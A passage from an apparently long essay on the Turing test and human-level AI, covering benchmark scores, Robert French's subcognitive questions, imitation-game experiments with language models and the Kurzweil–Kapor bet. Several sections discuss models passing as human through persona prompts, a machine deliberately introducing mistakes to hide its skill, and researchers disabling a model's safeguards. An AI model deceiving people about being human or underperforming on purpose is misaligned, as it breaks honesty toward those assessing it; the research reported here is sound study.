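| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-4.5: 0%; GPT-5: 9.9% | 72.9% (top verified score on 3 February) | 60% on average |
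| Remote Labor Index | GPT-5: 1.7% | 16.1% (July) | 100%, since professionals' work is the standard |

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore remains uncertain how far beyond 16 hours the best models can go. A 16-hour horizon is more than 30 times GPT-4.5's.

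AI had closed the gap with the average person on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates candidate answers in different ways and then judges which is best. It scored 72.9% on the benchmark's semi-private puzzles, the highest verified score at that date. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%, six months after GPT-5 had scored 9.9%. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 2.3 times the human panel's $17 and well within the fivefold limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

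AI agents have improved quickly at paid remote work, but from a very low start. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the gap may be smaller now.

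Even a model with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would be untested on many kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and project management because these jobs involve dealing with clients or coworkers, and search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two others for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models that score higher to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole digital professions.

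METR is similarly cautious about its own measurements. Its tasks come with clear instructions, unlike most jobs. METR compares the people who do its tasks to new hires, who know little about the project, and says that an experienced employee could do more in the same time. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A model with a long time horizon could therefore still do poorly at a real job.

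Physical work is the other large gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, though self-driving cars are an exception. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's definition nor Chen and colleagues' requires physical work, so a system could meet either one without a robot body.

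## Must a human-level AI be able to pass?

Turing conceded that a machine might think and still do badly in the imitation game, just as a man would do badly at pretending to be a computer. He therefore treated passing as sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but not as necessary for thinking.

### A test that only seagulls could pass

Turing conceded that a machine might think and still fail his test, but the cognitive scientist Robert French thought this mattered more than Turing had allowed. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French accepted Turing's claim that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but disputed his claim that someone would be able to build one fairly soon. He argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so the test detects human intelligence but is nearly useless for detecting any other kind.

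He illustrated this with a parable. The only flying animals on a Nordic island are seagulls, and the island's two philosophers want to define flight. Every definition they try has a counterexample. A thrown pebble moves through the air, a balloon stays up, and penguins have wings and feathers. So they agree on a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The philosophers may run any experiment, but they see only the screens. If they can never tell which is the seagull, the machine can fly.

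Anything that passed French's seagull test would certainly be flying, and the test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles. But helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. French concluded that the philosophers in his parable had a test for "flight as practiced by a Nordic seagull."

The parable shows that passing a test can be perfectly reliable evidence of an ability even if failing it tells us nothing. The Turing test is like this if conversation reveals human quirks that have nothing to do with intelligence, just as a seagull's way of dipping in flight has nothing to do with being able to fly. French thought he could write questions that would reveal such quirks.

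### Rating Flugly

French called his questions "subcognitive" because the answers depend on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. One kind uses the fact that people recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog". A judge could measure this effect for many pairs of words in a sample of people, then give both witnesses the same task. The witness whose times are closer to the sample's should be the human. French thought a machine would fail because nobody can work out in advance how strongly every concept brings every other to mind.

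French's other main kind of question uses invented words. The judge asks a sample of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how well a made-up name suits various things. She then asks the witnesses the same questions and compares their answers with the sample's averages. The questions in the table are French's, but the numbers are invented.

| Question | Average of people polled | Witness A | Witness B |
|---|---|---|---|
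| "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "Flugblogs" for a computer company | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| "Flugblogs" for air-filled bags worn to walk on water | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| "Flugly" for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| "Flugly" for a glamorous film star | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Witness A's answers differ from the averages by 6 points in total and Witness B's by 17, so the judge names A as the human. French suggested asking 50 to 100 questions, which would reduce the effect of one person's odd tastes. He attributed the ratings to the words that "Flugly" faintly brings to mind. "Cuddly", "snugly" and the Ugly Duckling make it a good name for a teddy bear, but "ugly" alone is enough to make it a bad one for a film star. A machine can't look up the answer because the word is made up.

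French's rule picks the witness closest to the average, so a machine that had learned to predict the averages would score close to zero in the table and beat Witness A, a real person. No individual has perfectly average tastes, so the judge would also have to treat answers that were too typical as suspicious.

French also devised questions about the body. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he asked what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like, and everyone he asked chose a foot waking up after being asleep. Another question tells the witness to press both palms together, fold down the middle fingers, and try to part the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A robot's designer would have no reason to copy this quirk, so a robot that tried the experiment would give itself away. (Kapor also appealed to embodiment when he bet against Kurzweil.)

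### Can the rules exclude such questions?

One reply is that these questions are unfair and judges shouldn't ask them. French answered that nobody can separate them from the fair ones. Intelligence involves making analogies and sorting things into categories, and questions that test these abilities draw on the same associations. Someone asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places has to recall or imagine children crawling under them. Even Turing's question about whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet depends on such associations. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, called the attempt to sort fair questions from unfair ones "necessarily doomed to failure" and recommended that AI researchers abandon the test.

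French is right that there is no sharp boundary, but organisers could ban the clear cases, such as reaction-time tasks and experiments with fingers, and leave in jokes and sonnets. They could also forbid judges to poll people beforehand. French himself added the assumption that judges may do this, which he felt sure Turing would accept, and both his timing test and his rating game depend on it. Without polling, a judge could compare a contestant's ratings of "Flugly" only with her own intuitions.

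French accepted that his test would also exclude many people. Intelligent people from other cultures, or with certain disabilities, would fail because their answers would differ from the local average. A brilliant engineer from another culture clearly has human-level intelligence, so passing a test she would fail can't be strictly necessary for having it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics have often objected on similar grounds that a test for AI shouldn't focus on the intelligence of one species.

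### Learning the associations from text

Another reply accepts the questions but denies that a machine needs a body to answer them. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to show this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. His program measured how strongly two words are associated by counting how often they appear near each other. For the film star, he considered only pages containing "glamorous". He counted those on which a word beginning "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", and divided by the number containing "actress". He made similar counts for the accountant and the teddy bear.

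| "Flugly" as the name of | Matching pages | Share | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 0.008% | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 0.018% | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 0.083% | 10 |

The ratings came out in the order French had expected. Turney allowed himself one attempt per question and chose the conversion to a ten-point scale in advance, so he couldn't keep adjusting the method to make the answers look human.

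French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the method failed on other questions. It ignored the end of the name, so "Fluviana" would have scored the same as "Flugly". When they asked 26 students to rate lawyers as various things, "slimeballs" ranked near the top, but Turney's program put it last. The program also rated each name almost identically as a father's and as a mother's (a correlation of 0.99), because "father" and "mother" usually occur close together.

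French and Labiouse added that improving the program would not be enough for it to pass. A well-prepared judge would try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it answered badly. As long as any were left, she could identify the machine. This is practical now, because a judge can question most language models before a test. It works best if the questions stay secret, since a developer who learned them could collect human answers and train the model on them.

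French's examples are no longer secret. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he wrote that someone had probably posted the result of the finger experiment online, or would after reading his article. He conceded that a machine with enough recorded human experience might answer such questions and pass. Later that year he was again convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future.

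Language models have since learned at least some associations of the kind French described. People tend to match invented words to shapes by their sound, so "maluma" seems round and "takete" spiky. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, on such words, and both answered "round" more often for the words that people find round. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a model invented words for an artificial language, and speakers of various languages could guess some of the meanings.

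Models do less well in closer comparisons. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) asked models that process both text and audio to rate words on scales such as sharp to round. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.579, and larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched people's ratings less closely than a small one did. An earlier study had reported a similar correlation, 0.59, for GPT-4's ratings of how much English words sound like what they mean, but *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) got quite different ratings when it tried to verify that result.

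The experiment closest to French's uses made-up words that follow a language's spelling patterns. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that large language models show little of the sensitivity to parts of words that governs how people process them. Its introduction also describes fastText, an older and much simpler program that learns meanings for short sequences of letters from ordinary text and reliably predicts people's judgments of made-up words.

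So French was probably wrong that only lived experience can supply these associations, since fastText has no body and learns many of them from text. His prediction that a prepared judge could expose a bodiless machine has held up better. A judge with a long, unpublished list of invented words might still catch a current model. However, these experiments compared ratings and did not test models trying to pass for a person in conversation. The judges GPT-4.5 fooled in San Diego did not have such a list.

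### Able to pass but not inclined to

A machine could also fail by knowing too much or answering too fast. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges who took ignorance as a sign of humanity were often right. Jones and Bergen also delayed each of the models' messages according to its length and the length of the message before it. Turing considered the objection that judges could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes".

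Hiding a skill is much easier than making up for a missing one. For example, a chess master can lose to a child on purpose. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would be given away by his slow arithmetic, but a computer can wait thirty seconds and get a digit wrong. Superhuman ability is therefore a poor reason to think a human-level AI couldn't pass, provided it knows roughly how good people are.

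A human-level AI could also fail because it is honest. Companies usually train their chat assistants to say that they are AI systems, and a company could train a model so firmly that no instruction would make it claim to be human. The model would then fail whenever a judge asked whether it was human, although its reasoning might be as good as before. French imagined such a machine in 2012. It announces that it is a computer, asks not to be questioned about falling off bicycles, and offers to discuss romantic poetry instead. French's machine would also fail because it has no body, but its refusal to pretend to be human would be enough on its own.

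A machine might refuse to deceive on moral grounds too, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example. Testers could tell it that the judge has agreed to be fooled, much as poker players accept bluffing. If it still refused, they could test the same ability without deception. They could ask it to write the replies of a character in a story, such as a bored student in an online chat, while a volunteer who knows the arrangement types the other half. If other readers couldn't tell the character's lines from a real student's, the machine would have shown that it can imitate a person without claiming to be one.

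The phrase "able to pass" can be stretched too far. It is natural to say that GPT-4.5 was able to pass all along, because the persona prompt changed only its instructions, not the model itself. But if a system could pass only after a year of retraining on human conversations, it would be more accurate to say that its developers could make it able to pass than that it already is.

Turing's theory of computers shows how far the phrase "able to pass" could be stretched. He pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can mimic any other digital computer. So if any computer can pass, a large enough machine that now runs only a payroll system could pass if someone loaded the right program. That is true of the hardware, but nobody would say that the payroll system can imitate people. The ability has to belong to the AI system as it stands, with the sort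 of instructions and tools that a user could give it.

### The case for necessity

French's argument and the honest machine are reasons to think that a human-level AI might fail. The opposing argument begins with the breadth of human-level ability:

1. A human-level AI can do every intellectual task that people can do.
2. Working out what someone else would say is an intellectual task that people can do.
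3. A system that can work out what a person would say can imitate that person by saying it.
4. So a human-level AI can imitate a person.

Novelists work out what someone else would say when they write dialogue, and lawyers do the same when they anticipate a witness's answers. But people do this imperfectly, especially when the other person is unlike them. A novelist who had to answer a stranger's questions for two hours as a fisherman from another country would make mistakes that a real fisherman would notice. An AI that matches people at this task is guaranteed only to imitate as well as a person does, which can be poorly, as the man who fails to pass for a computer shows. Such an imitation might fool a judge during five minutes of small talk, but not a judge who had prepared.

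A better argument is that an AI able to do all the intellectual work people do could repeat the work that made a machine pass. Researchers and engineers built GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen found a prompt that made it pass. The AI could do the same, and could also practise on volunteers. If it couldn't play the game itself, it could build or instruct a machine that could. This supports the claim that some machine would be able to pass soon after a human-level AI existed, which is what matters for forecasting both events. It doesn't prove that the human-level AI itself would be able to pass. The argument covers only the kinds of test that people have already built a machine to pass, which so far means short ones with lay judges.

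Some definitions of human-level AI require the ability to pass, so no further argument is needed. If the term means a system that can do anything a person can do by thinking and typing, then a system that couldn't convince a stranger in a chat that it was human would not meet the definition, because people can convince strangers that they are human.

A machine has to deceive to pass a Turing test, whereas people can pass just by being human and answering truthfully. Someone who doubts that human-level AI must be able to pass might therefore argue that seeming human is not an intellectual task, or that the definition of human-level AI should exclude it. Under the definition that Daniel Story attributed to Chen and colleagues, general intelligence requires the ability to do "almost all" cognitive tasks, so a system could fail at this one and still qualify.

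### A remote worker that was never trained to imitate people

Suppose a system can do every job a person could do from home with a computer, and do it as well as the best professionals at a competitive price. Its developers trained it on code, technical documents and simulated office work, but never to imitate people. It writes clear emails, but anyone who chats with it for a minute can tell it is a machine. Whether it is human-level AI, and so a counterexample to the claim that human-level AI must be able to pass a Turing test, depends on the definition of human-level AI.

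| Definition of human-level AI | Does the system qualify? | Must a qualifying system be able to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tests that includes a Turing test | No | Yes, by definition |
| Outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Yes | No, though some of the jobs require similar skills |
| Sufficient breadth and depth of ability | Yes | No, adequate conversation is enough |
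| Can do every intellectual task a person can do | Only if seeming human doesn't count as a task | Yes, if seeming human counts |

The occupational definition comes closest to requiring that a human-level AI be able to pass. Its occupations include ghostwriting and writing fiction, and a first-rate ghostwriter can write in someone else's voice. A system that did these jobs better than 90% of professionals could probably imitate people without being trained to, and its machine-like emails would then show only how it writes by default. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform professionals on only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation. Persuading a suspicious judge that you are human is unlikely to be one of those tasks, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to pass.

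Developers are unlikely to accidentally build a human-level AI that can't pass a Turing test. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text, most of which people wrote, so they get a great deal of practice at continuing human writing before anyone trains them to be assistants. Someone who expects human-level AI to grow out of language models can therefore be fairly confident that it will be able to pass a short test with ordinary judges, even though most definitions don't require it. They should be less confident if the judge brings a hundred unpublished questions like French's, and less confident still if they expect human-level AI to come from a system that learned mainly from something other than human writing.

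## Do longer and harder versions of the test come closer to human-level AI?

In the San Diego experiments, language models passed three-party tests in games of five or fifteen minutes, but one of these models, GPT-5, failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A harder test might have exposed it. Experimenters have tried to make the test harder by lengthening the games, recruiting judges who know more about AI or about the witness's world, moving from text to speech and images, and asking a machine to impersonate a particular person.

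A harder test is better evidence of human-level AI only if the extra difficulty comes from an ability that people use in intellectual work. French's questions about whether "Flugly" suits a teddy bear are hard for a machine, but hardly any job depends on the answers.

### Longer conversations

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each of 36 volunteers judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and guessed which was the person's before asking the next question. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and three were so unsure that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided.

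The researchers had predicted, before collecting any data, that Finns would beat chance, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Instead, ChatGPT 5.2 passed by the standard they had set in advance. The study was small, though. Leaving out the undecided judges, 17 of 33 were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

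These games lasted a long time, but judges asked a median of only five questions, while conversations in San Diego's fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages. There seems to be no published experiment in which judges questioned a modern language model continuously for an hour or more.

Shorter experiments suggest that extra length helps judges who ask the questions more than it helps people who read finished conversations. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues showed judges transcripts of up to 48 messages, and the judges were only slightly more accurate on the longer ones. In *The Collective Turing Test*, the length of an online discussion had no significant effect on whether readers could spot the generated one (p = 0.36), and readers did little better than chance on threads of 16 posts.

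Zhang and colleagues also ran live three-party games of one to 20 exchanges. Judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, because it answered personal questions badly, showed too much knowledge of technical jargon and sometimes identified itself as an AI. When the researchers replaced it with LLaMA-3-70B and disabled that model's safeguards, the judges made some mistakes, but they became more accurate as the number of exchanges rose.

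A simple calculation shows why length should matter. Suppose a machine gives itself away in 2% of its replies. Its chance of getting through the game is then 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each reply:

| Replies in the game | Chance that the machine never gives itself away |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85% |
| 22 | 64% |
| 200 | 2% |

A longer test makes small differences between the machine and a person easier to detect, including differences that have nothing to do with ability. For example, a long test is more likely than a short one to reveal that the machine misuses slang, but the judge learns nothing from that about whether the machine can do a job.

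A two-hour conversation is too short to test memory much. If both sides typed at 40 words a minute without a pause, they would produce fewer than 10,000 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The system that Wellyanto and colleagues built to impersonate one of their authors received about 31,000 tokens of instructions and old messages before each reply, and the model behind it could take up to a million. Such a model can have the entire two-hour conversation in its input. An employee has to remember what a client wanted months earlier, and a test of that kind of memory would have to last for months.

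### Speech, images and groups

Judges identify machines much more easily when they can hear them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 28 people talking to the systems and collected conversations between two people. They discarded any recording in which a system identified itself as an AI. 397 players of an online game listened to the recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human.

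Players called real people human in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones. They called the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time. The recordings typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds and the players couldn't ask questions, yet they did better than many judges have done in fifteen minutes of typed conversation.

Li and colleagues then had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to humans in following the conversation, staying consistent and pronouncing words correctly. They fell short on rhythm, emphasis, hesitation and emotion, and they agreed, apologised and gave thanks too readily. Speech made the test harder because the systems sounded wrong. Engineers could fix that without improving the systems' reasoning, and a mute person who can't pass the test is no less intelligent for it. The systems date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

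Zhang and colleagues added images to the test, collecting answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They ran 72,191 tests, some with AI judges and the rest with 1,916 human judges. In most of these tests, a judge saw one answer and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Judges who were guessing would average 50% in the last column.

| Task | People's answers correctly identified | Machines' answers correctly identified | Average |
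|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour in a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The judges did slightly better than chance on every task, and no task stood out as much harder to fake. Many of the systems were specialised programs rather than general models, and different systems did different tasks, so passing six tests of this kind would not show that one machine could do all six tasks.

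The tests also did not reward skill. Judges decided whether an answer looked human, and a machine can give a good answer that no person would give. The captioning program GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on the standard measures of caption quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for a person's. Zhang and colleagues found very little correlation between how well a machine imitated people and its scores on the usual measures of AI performance. Their tests involve vision, which many jobs require, but they measure how humanlike a machine's vision is rather than how good it is.

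Experimenters have also tried group conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language models chatted in rooms of four for three minutes. Everyone, including the models, then had to identify the humans in their room without knowing how many there were. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people. A group may even help a machine, because it can say little while others keep the conversation going.

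### Expert, trained and paid judges

In some experiments, people who know more about AI are better at detecting it. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges but were no better at recognising human ones. In Li and colleagues' speech game, the players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar.

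Hager and colleagues reused the data from the five-minute text games in San Diego and found, by contrast, no consistent relationship between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. The judges were students and paid volunteers who rated their own knowledge, so few of them may have been real experts. The persona prompt may also have removed the signs that chatbot users look for, such as long and tidy replies.

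Zhang and colleagues briefly trained some judges by telling them after each practice answer whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. The judges improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Finding out how good people can get would take longer training, perhaps against the same model used in the test.

Language models make poor judges when they have to ask the questions themselves. Researchers at Université Paris Cité let seven models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ask a hidden witness up to ten questions per game, according to Inc. Russia. The models identified an AI witness in only three of 98 games. All three of those witnesses had short instructions, and the models never caught a witness playing a detailed character, a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet. Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged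 finished transcripts more accurately than people did.

Paying judges for correct answers should make them try harder, but there is little evidence on this. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play their impersonation game without any machine. A correct verdict earned the judge and the real target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample that small. Every judge in these groups played for money, so the result can't show what difference the money made.

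Expertise in AI is also the wrong kind for measuring human-level ability. An expert on language models knows which punctuation patterns to look for, and a machine that avoids them has only become harder to detect. A tax accountant questioning a witness who claims to be a tax accountant would instead test knowledge that people are paid to have.

### Judges who know the witness's world

Sociologists have used imitation games for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. Judges who belong to the group can usually identify outsiders by their language. Segersven and Henttonen point out that even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. ChatGPT 5.2 did not have this difficulty. In 23 rounds of the Finnish test, judges said an answer must be human because it used colloquial Finnish. They were right in two rounds, wrong in 15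 and undecided in six.

The judges had the local knowledge they needed, but their belief about what a language model can write was outdated. They did modestly better when they asked about technical limits of AI or about personal memories and tastes. ChatGPT's instructions also helped it by telling it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. The experimenters had described the experiment to the model and asked it for a suitable prompt, and it proposed the character, a Finn between 18 and 35 who forgets details and types quickly on a phone.

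Experience of a shared activity may be harder to fake than a shared language. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French thought this sort of bodily experience would expose a machine. It matters a great deal to climbers but very little to most office workers.

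Wellyanto and colleagues took shared background furthest, using judges who had known the target, a co-author of the paper, for two to 13 years. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge talks for up to ten minutes with two participants in one chat room and decides which is the target. When the machine and one of the target's friends both impersonated him, judges picked the machine as the real target in seven of ten rounds. When the machine faced the target himself, they picked it in seven of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

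The rules made the impersonator harder to detect. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and players could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game too easy for the judges. The judges also didn't know that an AI was playing, and only six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected one. The author had to handle two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

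The machine overdid the author's habits, repeating the same greeting and the same pair of emojis. It didn't push back when a judge called it incompetent, though the author would have. It had ten years of his messages but seldom used what they contained, even when a remark called for it. Recognizing when an old fact has become relevant is an ability people use at work, but it can be tested without anyone impersonating a friend.

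### The Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a far more demanding version, the Total Turing Test, in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). The machine must be a robot that can do everything people can do with objects and with one another, as well as in conversation, and nobody should be able to tell its performance from a person's. Harnad reasoned that we credit other people with minds because of everything they do, not just the messages they type.

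He also thought that the test could withstand Searle's Chinese Room argument. In the room, Searle only has to shuffle symbols, but a robot also needs sensors, which turn light and pressure into signals. Searle can't do a camera's work by following rules on paper. If he does the seeing himself, he really sees, and if he leaves it to the camera, he is no longer the whole system.

A robot that passed as an ordinary person in everything, for years, would have an ordinary person's abilities. It would therefore be human-level AI if the term means matching one ordinary person. Passing would not show that the robot outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation, which no ordinary person does. No robot is close to passing this test, because robots still struggle outside controlled settings.

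The Total Turing Test is also too strict as a measure of intellectual work, because a system that could do every office job but had no hands would fail it. So the test requires more physical ability than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but it is less demanding in another respect.

### Which conditions test abilities that people use at work?

The table sorts the ways of making a test harder by what they require of the machine.

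| Added condition | What the machine needs | Does intellectual work depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours instead of five minutes | Fewer slips, and consistent answers | Partly |
| Judges who know AI well | The ability to hide signs of machine writing | No |
| Judges from the same culture or hobby | Local speech and plausible experiences | Sometimes, as in sales |
| Speech | Natural timing and tone | Only in jobs done by voice |
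| Pictures, judged for humanlike answers | Human habits of seeing | Seeing matters, but the habits don't |
| Impersonating a named person | That person's style and history | Rarely |
| Physical action | Movement and touch | No |
| Judges who practise the witness's claimed profession | Professional knowledge | Yes |
| Judges who teach something new and then test it | Learning during the conversation | Yes |
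| Weeks of contact and a shared project | Lasting memory, planning and correcting mistakes | Yes |

Nearly all the experiments described above fall in the first seven rows. We would learn much more about human-level AI from the last three. For example, a judge could invent a card game, spend ten minutes explaining it to both witnesses, play a few hands and then change a rule. The machine couldn't have seen the game in training. It could claim to be bad at cards, as a persona prompt might tell it to, but that excuse would look weak next to a person who was trying to play.

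Professional questions are a weaker test than they seem because it is easier to talk like an expert than to do an expert's work. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, then answered written questions about the field alongside a physicist. Most of the physicists who compared the answers couldn't tell which were his. Collins understood the field well enough to discuss it, but he couldn't have done the research. A machine might similarly pass as an engineer without being able to design a bridge.

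### Would a hard enough test entail human-level AI?

Some longer and harder tests do come closer. Suppose a judge hires both witnesses to work remotely for a year, gives them the same projects and examines everything they produce. If the person can do the work and the machine can't, the judge will find out, so a machine that reliably passed would be able to do the job.

This entailment holds because the test contains the work. Two features of the test then limit how much a pass can show.

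The first is the human witness, because the machine needs to look only as capable as a person might be. If the witness knows nothing about tax, the machine can say that it doesn't either. To test for the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, the organisers would need a separate test for every non-physical occupation, each with a leading professional as the human witness. They would also need a different measure of success, because AGI in this sense must outperform most professionals, whereas a machine passes a Turing test by being indistinguishable from one.

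The second is time, because a judge can set only tasks that a person could finish before the test ends. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor calls for two-hour interviews, and one forecasting question asks for a two-hour adversarial test, so neither can include a project that takes a professional a week. METR found that GPT-5's chance of success fell as tasks grew longer, so a model could handle every task that fits into a two-hour interview and still be unable to finish a week's work.

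Defenders of a long adversarial test can reply that passing it would be good evidence that a machine can do a week's work, even if the test is much shorter. A person who reasons well for two hours about unfamiliar problems can usually manage a longer project too. But that pattern comes from experience with people, and machines have already broken similar patterns. Judges took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did real people, yet it failed puzzles that most adults can solve. A two-hour test with prepared judges would still be much better evidence than any test yet tried, since a machine with narrow abilities would have many more chances to fail.

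In the year-long test, the judge learns about the machine's ability from the projects, and the disguise adds nothing. Several proposed replacements for the Turing test drop the disguise. In *Intelligence Is Not Deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar proposes a community-based test, in which people who deal with a system over time decide whether to regard it as intelligent. A machine that always admits to being a machine could pass, and prolonged contact would let people see whether it remembers, learns and recovers from errors.

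Pantsar's test still depends on what people are willing to believe. A community might too readily credit a charming system with intelligence, or refuse to credit any machine with it. The test would also be hard to bet on, because a community may never reach a definite verdict.

Other proposals give the machine a set task. Port's *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana* describes the Marcus test, in which a system watches a film or television programme and answers questions about it, such as why a character is laughing or whether a remark was sarcastic. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an August 2026 article in *Science* argued that the Turing test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes how people discuss AGI, although researchers stopped using the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The Remote Labor Index already tests AI systems on work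 without requiring them to pass as human.

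## What would it take to win the Kurzweil–Kapor bet?

For Kurzweil to win the bet, a computer will have to get through a much longer interrogation than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 faced. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil predicted that one would. They staked $20,000, and each wrote an essay on why he expected to win (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

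The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit, administers the bet through its Long Bets website. Wired reported in 2002 that stakes on the site count as charitable donations, so neither man will get his money back. Long Bets invests the stakes and keeps half the growth for the foundation. The other half goes toward the final payment, which could be much larger than $20,000. The site allows only even odds and outright wins, so if a computer narrowly fails in 2029, Kapor wins the whole bet.

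### How a trial works

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor. A single trial goes as follows:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, choose a third person to hold the middle ground between them. These three form the committee. If the two sides can't agree on the third member, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", the rules' name for the human witnesses. The judges must not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
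3. Whoever called for the test supplies one computer.
4. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text chat for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
5. Each judge says whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

At least two of the three judges must call the computer human, and its median rank must be equal to or higher than the median ranks of at least two foils.

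The foils and the computer all try to seem as human as possible, and all may invent their life stories. Kurzweil thought the computer had the harder task, because the foils can describe their own lives while it has to make one up and keep it consistent. He added that most people couldn't invent a fully convincing life story. If he is right, passing requires a skill that many intelligent people lack, which is a reason to doubt that every human-level AI could pass.

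The rules bar judges and foils whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, and give using an external computer as an example. Taken literally, this would exclude almost everyone, so the sensible reading is that nobody may use a machine's help during the test. That restriction would favour the computer being tested, because the detector GPTZero was far better than the San Diego judges at telling models from people.

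The committee could still make the test hard without software by choosing judges who have practised exposing language models. Kapor's side could press for such judges. The rules allow them but don't require them, so the difficulty of the test depends largely on which judges the three committee members can agree on.

### Fooling two judges out of three

Suppose each judge calls the computer human with probability p, independently of the others. There are three ways to fool exactly two judges, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way to fool all three, with probability p³. The chance of meeting the first condition is therefore:

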